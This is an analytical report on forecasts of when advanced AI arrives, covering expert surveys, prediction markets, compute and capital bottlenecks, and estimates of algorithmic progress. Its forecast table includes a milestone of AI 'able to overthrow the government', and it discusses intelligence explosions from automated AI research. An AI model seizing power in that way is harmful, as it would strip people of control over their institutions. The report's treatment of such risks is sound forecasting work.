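Erdil has since moved his median for full automation to 2040, about five years earlier than in the essay. He gave the new date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November. He now works at Google DeepMind.

Erdil's view of the next few years has changed more than his median has. In 2025 he put the chance of a software-only singularity within a decade at about 10%. He now puts it at 10–20% within the next three years. Patel summarises Erdil's position as about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. The 2025 and 2026 definitions may not match exactly, but Erdil clearly takes a sudden acceleration more seriously than he did.

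Erdil's forecast has a median of 2040 but still includes a sizeable chance of superhuman AI within three years, because it combines two possible courses of events: a fast one in which automated research takes off, and a slower one in which the whole economy has to be built up first. Quoting only the 2040 date would hide the fast one. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance is enough to require a serious plan.

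Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that will be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

Individual forecasters with striking views may be more inclined to publish. Surveys reduce this problem by asking a fixed group the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), one of the most recent, reports answers collected from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both this wave and the first one in 2025.

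The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. Panellists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

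The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That puts their unconditional median in the late 2050s, although a calculation from group medians only approximates what any one expert thinks. The panel might also take some time to agree that AGI had arrived.

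The older survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023, gave a similar median of 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, notes that this median was 13 years earlier than in the survey conducted a year before. It also reports that changing the wording while keeping the definition the same can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

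Both groups have underestimated recent progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Patel notes that AI solved one in 88 hours less than two years later. Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet AI had reached 94% by September. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

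These errors discredit the late dates only to the extent that test scores track the automation of work. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores, so a panel that underestimates scores may well have timelines that are too long. But the connection is loose, as Erdil's distrust of benchmarks shows.

Prediction platforms give much earlier dates than the surveys. In mid-2026 the community forecast on Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, was 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI". For "weakly general" AI it was 3 September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters. Neither question is about superintelligence. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the "general AI" question hosted on another site, lists some of the criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which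 judges ask difficult questions by text, image and audio and try to tell it from a human. Sarma and colleagues mention that the platform's criteria also include robotics. A system could meet the criteria without matching top experts, and one that matched top experts at office work could still fail because it lacked a good robot.

### The forecasts in one table

The table gives each forecast in its original terms and adds a standard milestone where the definition is close enough. Forecasts marked "earlier" predate METR's report.

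| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast | Method | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 Nov 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Extrapolation and model | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Extrapolation and model | Yes |
| Patel | 13 Nov 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field (about TED-AI) | By 2030 | Judgement | Not stated |
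| Christiano | 16 Nov 2026 | Able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Judgement | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | 18 Nov 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement | Yes |
| Sentinel | Reported 19 Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Group forecast | Not stated |
| Erdil | 27 Nov 2026 | More competent than any expert, after an intelligence explosion (TED-AI or higher) | About 20% before 2029 | Judgement | Not stated |
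| Erdil | 27 Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement | Not stated |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 (earlier) | General AI | Nov 2030 | Open platform | No |
| Expert panel | Apr–May 2026 (earlier) | AGI, as the panel defines it | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 | Survey | No |
| Superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 (earlier) | AGI, as the panel defines it | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2047 | Survey | No |
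| Todd | Spring 2026 (earlier) | AGI and an intelligence explosion | 3–4 years on trend, 1–2 with acceleration | Extrapolation | Not stated |
| Erdil | 2025 (earlier) | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045 | Revenue and computing trends | Not stated |
| AI researchers | Oct 2023 (earlier) | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Survey | No |

Only some rows allow a direct comparison. Mowshowitz gives odds for the same event in the same year as Lifland and colleagues. Patel's forecast can be compared with the 35–65% for TED-AI. Erdil's 20% can too, although his deadline is a year later and he counts only AI that arrives through an intelligence explosion.

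Erdil's 2040 date is for AI having actually taken over remote jobs, which also requires building enough data centres to run it. The working test for TED-AI also concerns remote jobs, but it requires only that a system *could* do them. On Erdil's view, TED-AI should therefore arrive before 2040, but he gives no figure for how long before.

The expert panel's AGI requires less skill than TED-AI, since a 90th-percentile professional is well below the top of a field, but it must also be on sale and affordable. The researchers' "every task" includes physical work, which neither SAR nor TED-AI requires. Adjusting these dates to a common milestone would mean guessing how fast robots will improve or prices will fall.

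### How common a date of 2040 or later is

Medians of 2040 or later are still normal in large surveys. The median expert on the spring panel gave 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. Among the forecasters in the table who gave dates in November 2026, only Erdil has a median as late as 2040.

The November forecasters are a small group, and their forecasts are not independent. They read the same METR report and often discuss their views with each other. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped Patel research and write his essay, and Patel then interviewed both Christiano and Kokotajlo. So their agreement on dates before 2030 should count for less than the same agreement among strangers. The panel, meanwhile, answered six months before METR's report, and some of its members have probably changed their forecasts since.

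Late dates seem to be most common among academics, economists and professional forecasters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Erdil's 2025 essay mentions the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks transformative AI might be more than a century away. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose timelines are also very long, work at Princeton.

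Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, which gives them an advantage in judging the next year or two. But they have money and reputations at stake, and they know less than economists about how quickly industries change. The two sides still agree on more than their forecast dates suggest. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts and did not choose between the fast and slow views. In February 2026 they thought progress by 2030 could plausibly level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

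## How long computing power can keep growing

Whether AI progress levels off before 2030 depends partly on how long companies can keep adding computing power. With more compute, a company can train larger models on more data, test more research ideas, and run more copies of the finished model or let each copy reason for longer. Performance on many tests also improves predictably as training compute grows, in patterns called scaling laws. Genewein and colleagues consider these laws a good guide over a limited range, although some simple ones have broken down.

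### How fast compute is growing

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and slightly faster since 2020. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a rate of five times a year for leading language models, with a 90% interval of four to six.

The latest part of this trend is partly guesswork, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this is roughly in line with the older trend.

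The world's total AI compute is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The capacity they sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

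Spending is still rising quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

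### Which parts of the growth can continue

Training compute grows fivefold a year because chips improve, training runs get longer and more chips work at once. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance, and companies spend about 3.5 times as much on their largest runs (1.5 × 3.5 ≈ 5). Spending has grown that fast because each year runs last 1.4 times as long and use about 2.5 times as many dollars' worth of chips at once (3.5 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5).

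Better chips are the most dependable of the three. Genewein and colleagues note that compute per dollar has improved at about this rate for six decades. But the gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Longer training runs will probably soon stop contributing to growth in computing power, because a company that trains one model for too long will finish behind a rival that started later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that on current trends the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless companies bought more chips. *Slowdown After 2028* compares hardware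 and reaches nearly the same figure, calculating that the computing power of a leading training system rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.

The remaining factor is how many chips a company can get, which depends on its money and the total supply. For a few years, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and 80% within five.

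After that they could grow only as fast as the world total. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, roughly 15% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

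### The limits and their dates

Electricity may be the easiest of these limits to overcome, though it gets the most public attention. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, and the power capacity of the largest single site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The consultancy McKinsey projects that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Information. The chip analyst Dylan Patel does not expect power to be a problem in the United States, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him. He thinks the country can add 20 gigawatts a year by building gas plants, restarting nuclear reactors and upgrading the grid. Four years at that rate would supply about half of McKinsey's worldwide figure.

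Dylan Patel expects the main shortages by 2030 to be in processors and memory. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the chip supply could support a training run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations by 2030. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they will reach the bottom of that range in late 2028 and the top in 2031. New factories would come too late to help much before then, because a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, and one ordered today would open around 2031. But manufacturers can upgrade existing factories in about two years, and they can sometimes raise output quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

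AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Patel thinks the shortage of this memory will be worse than those of processors or power, but it does not seem to have held back new hardware yet. Epoch AI measures how much work the world's chips can do when running AI agents, taking into account memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

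Capital may become scarce earlier. Investment by five of the largest data-centre owners (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that their combined investment would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). All five companies are still profitable and can borrow or sell shares, so passing this point does not in itself limit investment, but further growth depends increasingly on how much outside investors are willing to risk.

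Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost flat until 2030, according to the consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The table adds a rough calculation of how this would affect the world's stock of AI compute. It assumes that total spending on AI chips follows these companies' spending, that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and that nobody retires old chips.

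| Year | Spending by the largest data-centre companies | Growth in the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.9-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.4-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.9-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6-fold |

In this calculation, compute grows about 13-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, compared with 81-fold if it kept tripling every year. Flat spending would therefore slow compute growth considerably without stopping it. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

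Construction time is a less obvious limit. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors will finance AI in stages and wait to see the returns on each stage before paying for a larger one. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At that rate, a single company would have $1 trillion worth of compute in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as simple extrapolation suggests.

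So far, construction has gone faster than that analysis assumed. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but now projects that it will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, about 2.5 times as much as today's largest site. The analysis also assumed that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president has since testified that it would triple in 2026. Microsoft did cut its 2026 spending plan because suppliers delivered capacity late, but only by $5 billion, or about 3%.

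| Limit | When it would slow growth | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | About 2027 | Epoch AI |
| Capital | 2028, when spending levels off | Analysts' consensus, from Vanguard |
| Chip production | By 2030 | Dylan Patel, in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* |
| Memory | By 2030 | Dylan Patel |
| Electricity | No serious limit foreseen in the United States | Dylan Patel |
| Construction time | Gradually, with a five-year delay to a trillion-dollar stock of compute | Epoch AI |

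These are the dates when growth would slow from its present rate. Shortages are already raising prices, and the cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The chip and memory dates are the least reliable because they come from a secondhand account of one analyst's forecast, though Epoch AI's older range for chip supply is consistent with them.

### What a slowdown would do to AI capabilities

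*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives the most direct estimate of how much a compute slowdown would delay AI. Its model has two parts. First, an AI system's time horizon depends on effective compute. Second, algorithmic efficiency improves as companies spend more compute on experiments, although new ideas become harder to find. After a while, efficiency grows at a fixed fraction, *r*, of the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then:

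growth in time horizon = *g* × (1 + *r*) × growth in compute

Here *g* is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The time horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute as long as *g* and *r* stay constant.

In their paper, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested whether *g* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods, so differences in performance should come mostly from compute. A single value of *g*, about 0.45, explained roughly 95% of the variation after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The fit covers only two families, and before the adjustment the benefit of extra compute seemed to shrink for the largest models.

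The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

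Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers, which the model leaves out, could matter more.

The relationship between compute and capability does not seem to have stayed fixed since 2024. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained only six points a year. Epoch AI reports no comparable jump in the growth of training compute, so much of the acceleration probably came from new methods and from letting models reason for longer.

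The paper's dates assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the recent doubling time at about three months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, just under four doublings short of a working month. AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2027 if the horizon doubles every three months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. Either date is early enough to avoid most of the delay that the paper predicts for this milestone, though harder milestones could still be delayed.

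### Why the limits matter more for late dates

A forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2028 can accept nearly every date in the table of limits. The chips that would matter already exist or will come from existing factories, and many of the sites are under construction. Two more years of fivefold annual growth would make the largest training run 25 times bigger. Only something sudden, such as a financial crash or a war that cut off chip supplies, would change the forecast much.

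For someone who expects superintelligence in 2040, most of the remaining progress has to happen after growth in computing power slows. If spending stops rising in 2030 and chips keep improving by 1.5 times a year, the same budget would buy 58 times more computing power by 2040. At today's rate of growth, the largest training runs gain that much in two and a half years. Progress in the 2030s would then depend mainly on better algorithms, or on AI researchers finding them faster.

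The date at which growth slows has a large effect on such forecasts. If a milestone needs a training run 1,000 times larger than today's, and algorithms are assumed not to improve for simplicity, fivefold yearly growth would let AI reach it in early 2031. If growth drops to 1.5-fold a year at the end of 2028, the date becomes early 2038. If it drops one year later, the date is early 2035, because one year of fivefold growth equals about four years of 1.5-fold growth. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts based on compute tend to have central dates in the 2030s, when this sensitivity is greatest.

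By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who has no idea how much compute superintelligence requires should consider it more likely to arrive in a year when compute grows quickly than in a year when it grows slowly. This is a reason to concentrate probability before about 2030 and leave a long tail after it, even without assuming that AI will automate research.

Slow construction would also delay full automation, the milestone in Erdil's forecast, even if a capable model already existed. But today's AI would become very cheap during a slow decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if investment stopped growing, better chips and software would still cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost just under $1,000 ten years later.

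### Whether AI can pay for its own growth

The most serious counterargument is that AI will raise all these limits. Higher revenue from AI would let companies buy more chips, and AI might help to design and build them faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe this as a feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better AI raises economic output, which finances more compute, which improves AI further. They also warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may constrain compute.

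The evidence on finance is fairly strong. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced $50 billion of investment in American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt since committed or issued for the project. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google-designed chips. Investors lend this money to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the loans. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

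Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies' compute. The partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. This would cost about $1 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives as an upper figure.

But most of the lenders are not relying on Anthropic alone, because Broadcom has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip loans. Those who lent the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and recover their money only after the other lenders do. They receive 8.5% interest, while the largest protected group receives 5.75%. Broadcom and Google can guarantee only a limited amount of debt, and these arrangements have not yet been through a downturn. They are good evidence that money will be available in 2027, but weaker evidence about 2030.

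There is much less evidence that AI can speed up the physical work. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that improved circuits in production chips. Epoch AI suggests that AI could also optimise construction projects and that robots could help build them, but calls this very speculative. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, the fastest project Epoch AI mentions, in 122 days, at a time when AI could do little of the engineering. Neither example is evidence that AI will soon shorten the four or five years it takes to build a chip factory.

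The reply also depends on when AI becomes valuable enough to fund this growth. If AI transforms the economy before 2030, revenue could support several more years of rapid growth in compute, but many fast forecasters expect superintelligence by 2030 anyway. If its economic effects stay modest until the mid-2030s, as some slow forecasters expect, it will not generate the trillions of dollars a year that continued growth requires. Spending in 2028 should give an early indication of whether rapid growth is continuing. Analysts expect about $1.2 trillion that year, whereas another two years of 70% growth from the 2026 level would bring it to $2.2 trillion.

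## Algorithmic progress and what it depends on

When growth in computing power slows, better algorithms will have to supply more of the remaining progress. Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. Researchers also disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving as fast if computing power did not grow.

### How researchers measure it

If a company trained its best model last year with 6 × 10²⁶ operations and matches that model's test scores this year with only 10²⁶, its training has become six times as efficient. The company can use less compute, or it can use as much as last year and get a better model. Last year's methods would have needed 36 × 10²⁶ operations to produce that better model, so effective compute has grown sixfold although the company has bought no extra chips. In a similar real case, the game-playing program AlphaZero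 matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, one year later with an eighth of the compute, according to a 2020 OpenAI estimate.

Such clean pairs are rare, so researchers usually estimate the rate from many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then used a simple formula:

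capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models that share their methods and data, within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Across these, *k* averaged 0.168. With the contribution of compute subtracted from the leading models' scores, the estimated rise in *b* was 0.297 points a year.

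A sixfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 6, or 0.30 points. A year of better methods therefore added about as many points as six times the compute would, as in the company example. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart on this scale.

Small errors in *k* change the result a lot. If extra compute helps less than the formula assumes, better methods must account for more of the improvement. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a *k* of 0.12 and a gain of twentyfold a year. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

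### Why the estimates differ

The best-known older figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and others, which finds a threefold gain a year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also lists a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using open models. The price-based estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them, so it lends the other figures less support than it appears to.

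*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher figures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the study tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

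| Source | What it covers | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, most capable models | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, most efficient models | Statistical model | 9× | 3–40× |
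| Epoch AI | All training | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | Trend lines, then judgement | 20× | 2–200× |

The ranges for Epoch AI and MIRI are 80% intervals. The others are 95% intervals or the spread across model families, so the widths of the ranges are not strictly comparable.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as training. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much more effort into later stages, such as teaching models to reason before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a tenfold gain on some tests, although these models need more compute for each answer.

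MIRI measured how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. This is probably easier than advancing the best models, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A forecast of superintelligence depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to copy.

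Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which Erdil wrote with Tamay Besiroglu, shows that choosing an easy target instead of a hard one can change the estimate about tenfold. In the MIRI study, the estimated gain was twofold a year at one capability level and 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two notoriously inefficient models had driven the result. Removing them lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

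Progress of several-fold a year seems fairly well supported, since quite different methods point to it. None of the exact figures deserves much confidence.

A higher estimate of algorithmic progress does not necessarily mean an earlier date for superintelligence, because forecasters can already see how fast AI is improving, and the estimate only affects how much of that improvement they attribute to algorithms rather than compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If efficiency grows tenfold, they account for 62%. The higher estimate therefore implies that the existing trend depends less on chips, provided that algorithms can advance without them.

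### Whether better algorithms need larger training runs

If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, it would have grown about a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Epoch AI finds this puzzling because the two models' designs are not very different. One possible explanation is that some methods are scale-dependent, helping larger training runs more. A company that keeps building bigger models would then measure steady algorithmic progress even if its researchers had stopped discovering new methods.

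In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older versions one at a time to measure how much each newer component improved efficiency. Most improved it less than twofold. All the tested changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so combining the measured gains from individual discoveries in this way can exaggerate their total effect.

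In experiments that trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target but only 1/29 to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The smaller improvements that researchers have made to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer improves efficiency 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which also helps more at large scale, multiplies efficiency by another 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it when measured in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, the combined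 gain might be only 20-fold.

These results imply that the measured speed of progress depends on the older model used for comparison. Suppose companies discovered nothing new and trained larger versions of a modern Transformer each year. Efficiency would appear to rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would not rise relative to an ordinary Transformer. The apparent gain would end if compute stopped growing.

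This is good evidence that one major past improvement depended on scale, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 extrapolates by a factor of more than 100,000. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the newer text. The experiments also leave out better data and everything developers have learned about reasoning models.

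*Algorithmic progress in language models* found almost no change over time in how much models benefit from scale. But it relied on historical models, and compute grew as methods improved over those years, so the two effects are hard to separate. Controlled experiments are more convincing on this point.

### What research effort can do without more compute

Some gains clearly don't require larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to reach GPT-2's level 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, so the runs that reach this level have become smaller.

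Better data is a likely reason. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often AI-generated text, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the best new one brought a tenfold gain. Data might keep improving without larger training runs, though nobody has shown that the improvements are independent of scale.

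Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show why it matters whether algorithmic gains depend on compute. In the usual formula, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. In an extreme scale-dependent version, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. If both start at 100 and researchers make algorithms ten times better, capability rises tenfold under the first formula and not at all under the second. If training compute then also increases tenfold, capability under the second formula rises a hundredfold.

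However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were looking for them. Companies expected more compute every year and had little reason to study how to use a fixed amount better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers might turn to this problem during a long compute shortage, as some university groups with small budgets already have. This is plausible, but no experiment has tested how much progress it would bring. The past dependence on scale is therefore a reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow when compute growth slows, though not necessarily in proportion.

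### Researchers and experiments

Compute can also limit algorithmic progress by limiting experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Economists describe this relationship with a research production function, a formula for how much research a company gets from given amounts of experiment compute and labour, which can come from people or AI.

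The Cobb-Douglas function, which *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies to AI, multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests these powers:

research output = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour rises tenfold while experiment compute stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. The company in the first example would need about three and a half months to achieve the sixfold efficiency gain that used to take a year. Labour can partly replace compute here, for instance because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully. But a tenfold increase in output would take 66 times the labour.

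Redwood Research also considers powers of 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put the gain between twofold and fivefold. Its figures assume that everyone works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would have to divide the work and sometimes duplicate it.

At the other extreme, the scarcer input sets the pace:

research output = min(labour, experiment compute)

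Labour and compute are measured so that one unit of labour fully uses one unit of compute. If the company starts with one unit of each, ten times the labour doesn't raise output, because the new researchers have no chips for their experiments. If it starts with two units of compute and one of labour, adding labour doubles output, which then stops rising because all the compute is in use.

In functions between the Cobb-Douglas and scarcer-input forms, extra labour helps, but only up to a ceiling. The table includes one such function, with a weight of 0.45 on compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas form and 0 in the scarcer-input form.

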